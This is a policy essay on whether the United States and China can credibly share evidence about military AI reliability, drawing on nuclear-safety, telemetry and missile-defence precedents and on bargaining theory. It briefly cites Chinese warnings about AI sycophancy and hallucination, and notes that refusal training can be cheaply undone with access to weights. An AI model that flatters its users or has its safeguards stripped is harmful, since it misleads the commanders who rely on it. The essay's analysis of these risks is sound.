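A government that cares about reliability has to pay people to test for it, and democracies struggle to hide large budget changes. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. The office oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions. Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called them reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be too few to oversee critical programmes.

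A rival could take the cuts as evidence that American AI would get less independent scrutiny. But the armed services run most trials themselves, so the number of trials needn't fall by half. The office also publishes an annual report on how weapons perform, and with a smaller staff, foreign readers may learn less from it.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment. It calls for an "AI-first" force, according to CNAS, and Hegseth wanted adoption at "wartime speed". The strategy is unusually open about risk but doesn't specify what failure rate the Pentagon would accept.

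The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 gave rivals evidence from a supplier about the reliability of military AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for lethal decisions. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. ARI describes the Pentagon as wanting to preserve full capabilities rather than accept the company's safeguards. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

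Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because the company knows its models better than any foreign intelligence service does, and criticising them put its military business at risk. But the company had other reasons to refuse, including its reputation for caution and its objection to surveillance. The warning concerned general-purpose models making lethal decisions, so it does not extend to the software that steers a drone boat.

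Asked about the quarrel in March, China's defence ministry warned against relying too heavily on AI in lethal decisions, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch #18*.

### What Chinese officers write about their own AI

Chinese military researchers have published fairly specific doubts about their own systems. Cheung and Lau cite experts who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations from defence research institutes reported uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress, and samples too small for confident conclusions. An engineer at a major aircraft design institute warned that language models can invent an aircraft's speed, weapons and radar range, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*.

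PLA Daily has also called AI sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" to military decisions, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Other writers fear that repeated errors could make officers stop trusting AI even when it is right.

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and counted nine that linked AI to data quality in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, but the share of it that discussed data quality still rose from about 0.9% to 3.1%. Mentions of fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026.

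Xi Jinping has removed most of China's top commanders, so a frightened officer may have good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness. New disciplinary rules warn against fabricated training results, which suggests that the leadership knows about the problem. Lim expects false reports to have far more effect on planning tools that use readiness and supply reports than on systems that rely on sensors. He found no article in the newspaper connecting such reports to the data that military AI depends on, and he can't tell whether its writers have missed the connection or aren't allowed to print it.

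### How each side could misread the other

This kind of evidence usually deserves more weight than an official assurance on the same point. DeepSeek couldn't choose CAISI's benchmarks, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have chosen to reveal the error at Minab. The doubts that Chinese officers publish in PLA Daily are weaker evidence, because it is an official newspaper and its editors know that foreigners read it.

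A country's criticism of its own military AI is particularly easy to misread. Suppose 80% of militaries that test their AI carefully let researchers publish its faults, and 40% of careless ones do. An American analyst who thought China equally likely to be careful or careless should, after reading such articles by Chinese researchers, raise the probability that it tests carefully from 50% to 67%. If the analyst instead took the articles as proof that Chinese AI doesn't work, American leaders might become too willing to risk a fight.

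Chinese analysts could make a similar mistake about the United States, where Congress, journalists and companies expose failures that China would keep secret. They might conclude from Minab and the testing cuts that American AI will fail in a war over Taiwan. They might also decide that it is likely to fire by accident, which could lead China to order its ships to shoot earlier. American planners could mistake a Chinese procurement notice for evidence of a working weapon and rush their own into service.

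## What nuclear and missile programmes show about sharing safety and test information

The United States and Russia have long faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Each wanted the other to believe that its weapons would not go off by accident, but neither wanted to reveal how they worked. Over six decades they published standards, compared safety procedures and exchanged recordings of missile tests. During that period, the Pentagon also once planned to fake a test result. The two countries had some success sharing safety information but much less showing how well their weapons performed.

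### A one-in-a-million standard

Nuclear surety covers the design features, procedures and tests that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Its best-known numerical requirement is for "one-point safety". A warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which has to detonate in a precise pattern to set off a nuclear explosion, but a fire or a plane crash might detonate it at a single point. The American standard requires that if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

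Proving this through trials alone would take about three million detonations, by the rule of three. Weapon designers instead used physics to calculate how a detonation would spread, looked for the point where an accident would compress the plutonium most, and tested that case. The Los Alamos laboratory ran a few dozen such experiments in 1960 and 1961. It kept them secret because the United States was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests and the experiments came close to breaking it.

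The United States later published the standard but not the warhead designs or the data behind them. Accidents gave outsiders a little evidence. American bombers carrying a total of eight nuclear bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The high explosive detonated in six of the bombs and scattered plutonium, but none produced a nuclear explosion. Six detonations without a nuclear explosion show only that the failure rate is probably below 39%, which would not have convinced a sceptical government that it was as low as one in a million.

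Even a state's calculations about its own weapons can be wrong. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that some American warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than their designers had believed. New three-dimensional computer simulations had exposed the problem.

A navy could apply the one-in-a-million figure to its drone boats, but it would give less protection than it does for warheads. The nuclear standard applies only after an accident has detonated the explosive, which hardly ever happens. For drone boats, the figure would apply to every encounter, so a busy fleet of 100 could meet it and still fire wrongly every few years. The navy would also have no equation to identify the worst encounter, whereas the laws of physics helped designers find the worst point in a warhead.

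### Telling Moscow about the locks

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records the decision and the need for extra money from Congress. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, officials wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or a deranged person firing one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

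American officials then let the Soviet Union know about the locks. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed American safeguards against unauthorised use in a public speech in December 1962. The United States shared the idea and general principle of the locks, but kept secret the codes and the details of how each lock fitted into its warhead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the United States as having shared the technology itself with its rival, but this is less well documented.

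This disclosure was probably safe because knowing that the weapons had locks wouldn't help the Soviets much in unlocking them. The Soviets did learn that killing the people who held the codes might disable the weapons, but the Pentagon could reduce that danger by giving the codes to more people.

It is hard to know how far Moscow believed the Americans. A government without locks could have made the same speech, although Congress's spending on them was some evidence that they existed. A rival couldn't tell whether American forces used them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had kept the launch-enabling codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. The Soviet Union eventually fitted coded locks to many of its weapons, but it had its own reasons to control its officers tightly, so the American example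 may not have been decisive.

The United States did not give every country the same help. RAND says that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. As a hypothetical example, if locks cut the yearly risk from each ready weapon by 80% but Pakistan then kept ten times as many weapons ready, the total risk would double.

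### What the weapons laboratories shared

The fullest exchange began after the Cold War. In December 1994 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, signed an agreement on warhead safety and security, which officials called WSSX. The U.S. and Russian governments' agreement allowed exchanges on three subjects:

- keeping warheads and their materials safe and secure during dismantlement
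- protecting warheads through external means, such as containers
- assessing what open publications revealed about warhead design, and recommending criteria for publishing such material

The agreement allowed the two sides to share only unclassified information, though either could mark a document as sensitive and limit who read it. A joint committee made all decisions by consensus. The agreement would last five years unless both governments renewed it, and either could leave earlier with six months' notice. A side that received technical advice gave up any right to sue over damage from using it.

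In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of interviews from 2012 to 2015, American and Russian participants explain how they kept secrets while working together. They began in 1992 with containers that could survive a fire or crash. The designers needed some sensitive information, such as the size and heat output of the Russian plutonium components, but a container doesn't reveal how a warhead explodes. Rady Ilkaev, from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, recalls that the Americans were ahead in technical safety and that his side wanted to learn from them.

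During the joint US-Soviet nuclear tests of 1988, Soviet experts feared that electrical interference in the measuring cables would reveal secrets about their device. Evgeny Avrorin, who took part, says it was difficult even to explain the concern without disclosing something sensitive. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which they didn't need for measuring the explosion's size. A navy could face the same difficulty with AI, because refusing a particular test image may reveal to a rival which kind of image fools the model.

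Later exchanges were more ambitious. Each side tested a system the other had built for monitoring stored warheads. At a workshop in 2000, American specialists described using a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians said the United States had "given us a gift". John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, left confident that Russian safety procedures for dismantling weapons were as rigorous as American ones.

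Ruminer's confidence is the clearest sign in these cases that safety exchanges can persuade an expert from the other side. He had met the engineers, questioned them and compared their paperwork with his own. But the people interviewed ran the programme and were proud of it, and the interviews offer little evidence of whether military planners in either country changed their minds. The exchange also concerned how carefully people handled warheads, and it gave neither side proof that the other's weapons would work in a war.

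One admission did touch on reliability. In December 1995 Jerry Freedman, an American official, asked Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, Lev Ryabev, what worried him most about maintaining the Russian arsenal without nuclear tests. Ryabev answered, "People." He explained that engineers would make subtle changes to the weapons over the years, and that their successors, who had never designed or tested one, might not recognise the risks. A military that keeps updating its AI models could have a similar problem, and its officers might be less willing than Ryabev was to admit it to a rival.

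The cooperation shrank after its first renewal in 2000. By the start of fiscal year 2003, Freedman says, funding was falling, the list of permitted topics was getting shorter, and worries about legal liability had made contracts harder to approve. The United States had paid for most of the work, and Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory says this inequality troubled the relationship. Ryabev had warned that if only one side benefited, the other would become suspicious.

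A more direct promise to share information achieved less. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) records a pledge by Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to exchange detailed information on their total warhead stockpiles and their safety and security. The two governments never set up the regular exchange they had planned. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that their monitoring arrangements covered various parts of both countries' nuclear complexes but conspicuously left out warhead facilities.

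### Recordings of missile tests

Missile telemetry is the closest precedent for giving a rival raw test data. During a test flight, a missile radios back measurements such as acceleration, fuel flow and the timing of each stage. Engineers use these to find out what went right or wrong, but a rival with suitable antennas can record them too.

For example, suppose the last stage of a missile has a thrust of 100,000 newtons, and its accelerometer reads 40 metres per second squared just before the engine stops. Mass is thrust divided by acceleration, so the missile has a mass of 2,500 kilograms at that moment. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kilograms of that, the missile can carry about 1,500 kilograms of warheads and equipment. Arms control treaties limited this kind of figure, and a satellite photograph couldn't reveal it.

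The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encrypting telemetry when that would impede verification. The two sides soon disagreed about when encryption impeded verification, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. The stricter START treaty of 1991 banned almost all encryption and required each side to hand over its recordings with the information needed to interpret them.

New START, which took effect in 2011, relaxed these rules. It dropped the general ban on encryption and provided for the two states to share test data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Each state chose which of its own launches to share. Russia considered the old rules one-sided because by then it was testing new long-range missiles and the United States was not.

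That choice would have mattered greatly if the purpose had been to prove reliability. Suppose a state launches ten missiles a year, each with a 50% chance of failing, and chooses which five launches to share after seeing the results. It could present five successes in about 62% of years. Radars and satellites would usually reveal that a missile had gone badly wrong, so concealing failures was harder than in this example. The treaty's negotiators mainly wanted to know what kinds of missiles the other side had, and five accurate recordings could help with that.

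Each side had good reason to believe the other's telemetry recordings, because it could compare them with signals it had collected itself. Sharing them was also fairly safe, since knowing how much a missile can carry doesn't make it much easier to shoot down. But the exchange depended on political relations. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026, which ended the legal basis for any exchange.

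Military AI has no close equivalent to missile telemetry. A missile has to radio its measurements home because it is destroyed at the end of its flight, so the treaties mostly barred states from hiding data they were already broadcasting. A drone boat can return with its records on board, and its navy can keep them secret. A rival would then have no recordings of its own to compare with whatever the navy chose to release.

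### Watching for a computer error together

The case most like AI was the Y2K bug, a problem in ordinary software. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that on 1 January 2000 they would treat "00" as 1900 and fail. A failure in a missile-warning system might blank its screens or, less likely, make it report an attack that wasn't happening. Russia had already had a scare in January 1995, when its radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket and an alert reached President Yeltsin.

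At a 1998 briefing in Moscow, the White House said that Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in principle to share data on missile launches. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined American officers at a temporary centre in Colorado, where they watched warning information from American sensors and had direct lines to Moscow. If a missile appeared on a Russian screen, the officers could check whether American sensors had detected it too.

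The United States showed Russia processed reports of launches, not the raw data from its satellites or the software that analysed it. Because the centre gave Russia a second source of information about launches, neither side had to prove that it had fixed its computers.

This helped only against accidents, because if the United States had launched a surprise attack, it could have shown the Russian officers an empty screen. An empty screen was therefore useful only to a Russian government that already thought a deliberate attack unlikely. Having officers in the room may have reassured Russia more than the data did, since the officers could see how their American colleagues behaved and phone home.

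The night passed without a false alarm. American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya, and these real launches could have added to any confusion. The date change disabled an American ground station that processed pictures from spy satellites, but it did not affect missile warning. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

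The deadline probably explains much of the success. Both governments knew the date of the possible failure, feared the same consequence and could close the centre a few weeks later. Russia even resumed work on the centre after suspending it earlier that year over NATO's war in Kosovo. AI errors have no such date, so officials can always put off preparing for them.

### A test the Pentagon planned to fake

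In all these exchanges, each side assumed that the other was not making up its results. The Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984, shows why a rival might not make that assumption. The interceptor was meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The Pentagon planned to make near misses look like hits by putting explosives in the target and blowing it up if the interceptor came close enough.

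The plan became public in August 1993, when four former Reagan administration officials told The New York Times that the programme had rigged the fourth test. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars countering American defences, and that the false information had also reached Congress.

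The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the plan existed but rejected the most serious charge. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The records showed that the interceptor collided with the target in the fourth test. It had steered with its own infrared sensor, contrary to allegations that it had followed a beacon on the target. The Army had made the target easier for that sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about it.

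*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states should reveal or hide weapons, gives a slightly different account, in which the test directors were ready to blow up the target in all of the first three tests but the interceptors missed by too much. GAO's account is probably more reliable because GAO examined the test records to answer this question.

Mahnken gives several reasons why the Pentagon gave up the deception. After the first two misses, it was hard to portray the system as highly reliable. The growth of the missile-defence programme made the deception difficult to maintain, and managers thought their staff should spend their time on other work. If Moscow had found out, it might also have doubted American technology in general.

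Once rivals suspect faking, the owner of a good weapon has a harder time proving that it works, even when it tests honestly. Suppose a good interceptor hits 80% of the time and narrowly misses 15%, while a bad one hits 20% of the time and narrowly misses 50%. A rival that considers the two equally likely and trusts the test should be 80% confident that the interceptor is good after seeing one apparent hit. If the rival knows that near misses will also look like hits, it should be only about 58% confident.

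Mahnken thinks the challenge of American technology made a strong impression on Soviet leaders, and quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, saying that they treated Reagan's announcement of the missile shield "as a real threat". This is good evidence that the announcement worried them, but almost no evidence about the effect of the rigged tests. Both of those tests failed, and the only success in the series was genuine.

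Mahnken still suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at capabilities it doesn't have, perhaps in poorly understood areas of science. He also warns that forcing a rival into expensive competition is less likely to work on China, because its economy is much stronger than the Soviet one was. Military AI adds a further reason for caution, because a government that bluffs about its AI to frighten China will find it harder to reassure China later with honest test results.

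### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

A state can also mislead others without planning to. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which made the Patriot missile, that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they had engaged. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths, not that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

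The Army's own estimates fell to about 70% success in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992 congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied television footage and concluded that the success rate was very low, possibly zero. The Army disputed their method because ordinary video is too slow to capture such fast objects clearly.

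The disagreement was partly about evidence. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly further, and many broke up on the way down, so it was hard to tell a warhead from a piece of fuel tank. The 9% figure counts only the best-documented cases, so the true rate may have been higher. But even if the Army's later figures were right, the public had heard a much higher success rate during the war.

The early claims still raised morale among people under attack, and they may have helped the United States keep Israel out of the war. The correction came too late to change that. A military that announces its AI's success rate in the first weeks of a war will face similar pressure.

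Missile defence has had other problems of this kind. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) found that the programme had inaccurately described some results of four of seven flight tests. Boeing and TRW, which made software for an interceptor, reported that a June 1997 test had met its main objectives despite some sensor abnormalities, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), which reviewed the results.

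These reviews embarrassed the Pentagon, but in the long run they may make American claims more believable, because foreign governments can see that an auditor outside the military sometimes gets access to the records and publishes unwelcome findings. Reviews are less valuable when they come late, though. GAO's report on the Homing Overlay tests came out ten years after the last test. Most of today's AI models would be obsolete after a delay that long.

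### Which conditions AI meets

Sharing worked best when inspectors had something physical to measure, the weapons changed slowly, safety information revealed little about performance, and both sides feared the same accident. No case fully met all four conditions. A drone boat with a separate safety gate comes closer to meeting them than a chatbot used for intelligence or planning. The gate is a small program that stops the gun from firing without an authorised order.

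| Condition | Nuclear or missile example | Drone boat with a safety gate | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something physical to measure | A missile's acceleration | Partly: its movements at sea | Hardly at all |
| Slow change | Missile types that serve for decades | Only if the navy freezes the software | No |
| Safety information that reveals little else | Containers and locks | Largely, for the gate | Partly, for rules on checking its output |
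| Shared fear of an accident | The 1999 centre | Probably | Probably |

For a system's owner, frequent testing can make up for frequent updates, so slow change may matter less than it seems. If a state tests a missile four times a year for 20 years without a failure, the 80 flights put an upper bound of about 3.8% on the failure rate. A navy that replaces its boat's software every month but stages 50 encounters a day has 1,500 trials of each version, enough for a bound of 0.2% if none fails. A rival would have to watch those trials every month to get the same benefit, and few militaries would allow that.

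Safety is harder to separate from performance in AI than in warheads. A good lock on a warhead doesn't increase its yield, but RAND points out that many AI safety techniques also make AI more useful. Developers can use human ratings to train a model to follow almost any set of values, and a test of whether a model can help with hacking could also help train it to hack. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

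RAND therefore recommends that the United States begin its exchanges with China on less technical matters, such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn something too. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers may well discover most American safety techniques by themselves, but a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress speeds up. Sharing the safety gate's code is less of a concern because it doesn't reveal how the boat recognises ships, although it could still show an enemy how to block the gun.

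The shared fear seems real, since Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up an incident channel. But fear alone didn't sustain WSSX, and it hasn't sustained official nuclear cooperation with China either. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026 to keep the experts in touch.

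Those contacts could be more useful than their modest agenda suggests. The American and Russian scientists who negotiated WSSX in a few short rounds in 1994 had already worked together on nuclear tests and containers. Baker notes that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. American and Chinese officers could likewise start by comparing how they investigate drone boat accidents, and leave the boats' targeting software for much later.

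## Would a rival want the other side's AI to be reliable?

If American and Chinese officers compare how they investigate drone boat accidents, both navies may end up with boats that are safer but also fight better. In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre accept that this gain in combat performance is the main drawback of their proposals on testing. A state therefore has to judge whether a rival's accident-prone AI or an improved version would endanger it more, and Horowitz and Scharre don't say how to do that.

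Governments could avoid the choice by sharing only methods that make a weapon safer without making it more effective. Horowitz suggests looking for a modern equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons, but thinks it is still unclear how this would work technically. A separate safety gate on a boat's gun is perhaps the closest candidate. Better testing of the software that recognises ships would also make the weapon more effective, because software that can tell a trawler from a destroyer is more likely to hit the destroyer as well as less likely to sink the trawler.

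### A warning system and a targeting system

A simple test, invented here for illustration, is whether better AI on the other side saves a rival more in accidents than it costs the rival in war. Let *d* be the fall in the yearly chance of an accident and *A* the rival's loss if one happens. Let *w* be the yearly chance of war and *E* the extra loss the rival would suffer in that war because the system works better. The rival gains if

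*d* × *A* > *w* × *E*

The table applies this to two systems, using invented numbers.

| | Early-warning system | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | Falls from 2% to 0.5% |
| Rival's loss from an accident | 100 | 10 |
| Expected gain from fewer accidents | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Expected cost in war (1% chance × extra loss of 50) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net effect on the rival | Gains 1.0 | Loses 0.35 |

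A rival has more reason to want the other side's nuclear warning system to be reliable than its targeting system, because a false warning could lead the other side to destroy the rival's cities, while a targeting error might sink one of its ships. The rival should want the warning system to be reliable unless the yearly chance of war is above 3%, and the targeting system unless that chance is above 0.3%.

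An estimate of 50 for the extra wartime loss is probably too high for many warning systems. Better warning mostly hurts a rival that plans to attack first, so a rival with no such plans gains more than the table shows.

The test also assumes that the chance of war stays the same, which could be a serious mistake. Suppose the rival would lose 200 in a war against the old targeting system and 250 in a war against the new one. If the improvement makes its owner bolder and the chance of war rises from 1% to 1.5%, the rival's expected loss from war rises by 1.75, far more than its expected loss from accidents falls. If the rival instead becomes more cautious and the chance of war falls from 1% to 0.7%, its expected loss from war falls by 0.25, not counting whatever it concedes to avoid fighting.

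A rival that would prefer the other side's targeting system to be bad should still want to know how good it is, to avoid starting a war it would lose.

### Officers who trust the machine too much

A more reliable machine can make an accident more likely if the people using it check it less carefully. Suppose an AI warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and officers catch 99% of them, so that one gets past them about every 1,000 years. If engineers cut false alarms to one every 50 years, but officers come to trust the system and catch only 90%, one would get through about every 500 years, twice as often as before.

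Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people overrate it. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted his own side's warning system and correctly reported its alert of American missiles as a malfunction, which made the United States safer that night.

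Too little trust can also be dangerous. A fast and accurate system could give leaders more time to find out that an alarm is false, but only if they trust the system. Horowitz therefore wants users' expectations to match how well the technology works, though he allows that slightly too much doubt may be useful in missile warning. So a rival should ask how often the software raises false alarms and how officers respond to them in exercises.

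A state that advertises its AI to deter a rival wants the rival to think the system almost never fails. But its own officers will see the same demonstrations, and they need to remember that the system does fail.

Demonstrations could also make the rival's AI more dangerous. Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to take risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. If the United States proved that its AI could track China's mobile missile launchers, Chinese leaders might lose some of that confidence and automate more of their warning and launch systems, which would make an accidental launch at the United States more likely. Horowitz doubts that tracking alone would make an attack practical, because the launchers could move before the weapons arrived, but Chinese leaders might not want to rely on that.

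### Why assurances are harder to believe than threats

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why a state's incentives to mislead depend on what it wants. In coercive bargaining, a state wants concessions, so it exaggerates how much it wants the thing in dispute and its willingness to fight for it. In reassurance, it wants to avoid opposition, so it exaggerates how compatible its goals are with the other side's.

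Yoder writes about goals, but the same incentives should affect claims about AI. A navy wants its boats to look deadly when it is making a threat and tightly controlled when it is offering reassurance. The United States and China may need to threaten and reassure each other at the same time, because states can bargain over one issue while trying to reassure each other about the rest.

Yoder concludes that reassurance is usually harder, partly because it burdens honest states more. A state that builds up its forces to show resolve can use them if it has to fight. A bluffer that intends to back down pays for the same forces and gets much less in return. But a peaceful state that limits its forces to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others too. A better test range improves a navy's boats, but a gate that disables the gun after ten minutes without an order makes the boats easier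 for any enemy to jam. A peaceful navy might refuse to fit the gate, so China couldn't safely treat the refusal as proof of hostile plans.

Public promises help less than one might expect. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but Yoder cites experiments in which they punished broken assurances less, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment with a more hopeful result, so the evidence is mixed.

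The scope of an assurance can also be unclear. Yoder notes that states with hostile aims try to attribute their uncooperative behaviour to issues the other side cares little about. Nazi Germany, for example, claimed in the 1930s that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. A state could similarly put strict safeguards on weapons that hardly matter to its rival. If China showed that its mine-hunting boats never fire without an order, the United States would learn little about how China would use AI-guided missiles in a war over Taiwan. This is less of a problem in bargaining, because a state gets better concessions by being honest about what it wants most.

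### What a rising power can prove

A country whose power is growing finds it especially hard to reassure others. While it is weak, it has good reason to cooperate even if its aims are hostile, because stronger states could stop its rise. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could see that China was mostly cooperative, but they knew a hostile China would have behaved in much the same way, so the United States hedged.

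Suppose a rising state would gain 2 today by removing the safeguards on its military AI and lose 5 from the opposition this provoked. It will keep the safeguards whatever its intentions. If its AI later improves so much that removing them would gain it 20 and still lose it only 5, a hostile state will remove them. Its earlier restraint was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave later. A threat is better evidence of later behaviour, since a rising state that is willing to fight now will probably be even more willing once it is stronger.

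This matters for military AI because some safeguards are only a small handicap while the technology is immature. A navy loses little by requiring an officer to approve every shot if its software can't yet be trusted to choose targets, but it loses a lot once the software is faster and more accurate than the officer. The rising power here is whichever country expects its AI to improve more than the other's, and that could be the United States.

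Yoder describes two ways the other side might learn more. It could oppose the rising state to a limited degree however that state behaves, which gives a hostile state less to gain from hiding its hostility. Or it could pull back from a region and see how the rising state behaves with fewer constraints. For example, the United States could reduce its patrols near China and watch whether China's uncrewed vessels became more aggressive. That might be quite informative, but if they did, the United States would already have given up its position.

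### Threats that need assurances

A threat works only if the target expects to be safe when it complies, so deterrence and reassurance don't always conflict. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states' demands often fail because the target fears punishment whether or not it complies. By his count, strong states prevail only a third of the time.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a related idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute with China. When China was described as more powerful, participants found its threats more credible but its assurances less credible. They found its assurances more credible when it had a history of restraint. They were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The experiment measured public opinion,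 and officials with access to intelligence might judge differently.

A state that proves its AI weapons work may therefore need to offer more assurance than before. In the earlier deterrence inequality, (*a* − *f*) × *D* > *V*, the proof raises *a*, the rival's chance of being attacked if it crosses the line. But the proof also raises *f*, the rival's chance of being attacked even if it doesn't cross the line, if it convinces the rival that the state is now strong enough to attack whenever it likes. If *a* and *f* rise by the same amount, the state gains no deterrence.

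A reputation for restraint is also easy to damage. Before he gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. As Cebul and colleagues note, the United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011. Other governments could remember this when an American official promises that a new weapon is only for defence.

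### Restraint that a hostile state could fake

Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which AI would give the United States overwhelming power, and rivals might attack first if they doubted American restraint.

In their model, a hostile state gains *V* by exploiting its advantage. Suppose it first pays a cost *m* to look restrained, and gets nothing back whatever it does later. Once it has the advantage, it compares

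*V* − *m* with −*m*

Since *m* appears on both sides, it doesn't affect the choice. A hostile state is also willing to pay *m* at the start, because the payment protects it from attack until it is strong. Spending heavily on AI safety research would therefore not, by itself, show that a state will hold back.

If the state instead loses *m* only when it breaks its promise, it holds back if *m* is at least *V*. For a state that could dominate the world, *V* might be larger than any penalty other countries could impose. For a navy deciding whether to let its drone boats fire first in a skirmish, *V* is much smaller, and the loss of trade or allies could be enough to deter it.

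One way to create such a penalty would be to keep many AI chips in a third country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest call ideas like this speculative, and note that an aggressive state might be strong enough to take the chips back.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases in which rivals are uncertain. Suppose China would attack only if it put the chance of an American attack above 30%, and it currently puts the chance at 35%. Measures that lowered its estimate to 28% would be enough to prevent an attack, although China would still be far from reassured. But rivals could also take a new rule for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

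### Showing the safeguards and hiding the performance

A navy could try to avoid this tension by proving only that its boats' guns never fire without authorization. It would show China the mechanism that blocks unauthorized fire but keep secret how often the guns hit their targets.

Whether a rival would want a safeguard to be reliable depends on the kind of safeguard. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and weapons that switch themselves off in certain places. The first kind has to determine who attacked whom, and each side would want criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. The second kind only has to determine its own location. If American boats couldn't fire within 50 miles of the Chinese coast, China would gain some protection without learning how accurate the boats are elsewhere. The navy would still have to worry that an enemy would falsify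 the boats' navigation signals to disable their guns.

China would have good reason to suspect a bluff in several situations:

- The navy can remove the safeguard quickly. Engineers with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests, so a lock outside the model is usually more convincing.
- The safeguard covers only part of the fleet. If 20 boats in 100 have gates, the other 80 can start a war.
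- The navy's conduct doesn't match its claims. Horowitz and Scharre warn that such statements "ring hollow", and a navy that praised its safeguards while cutting its testing staff would invite this reaction.

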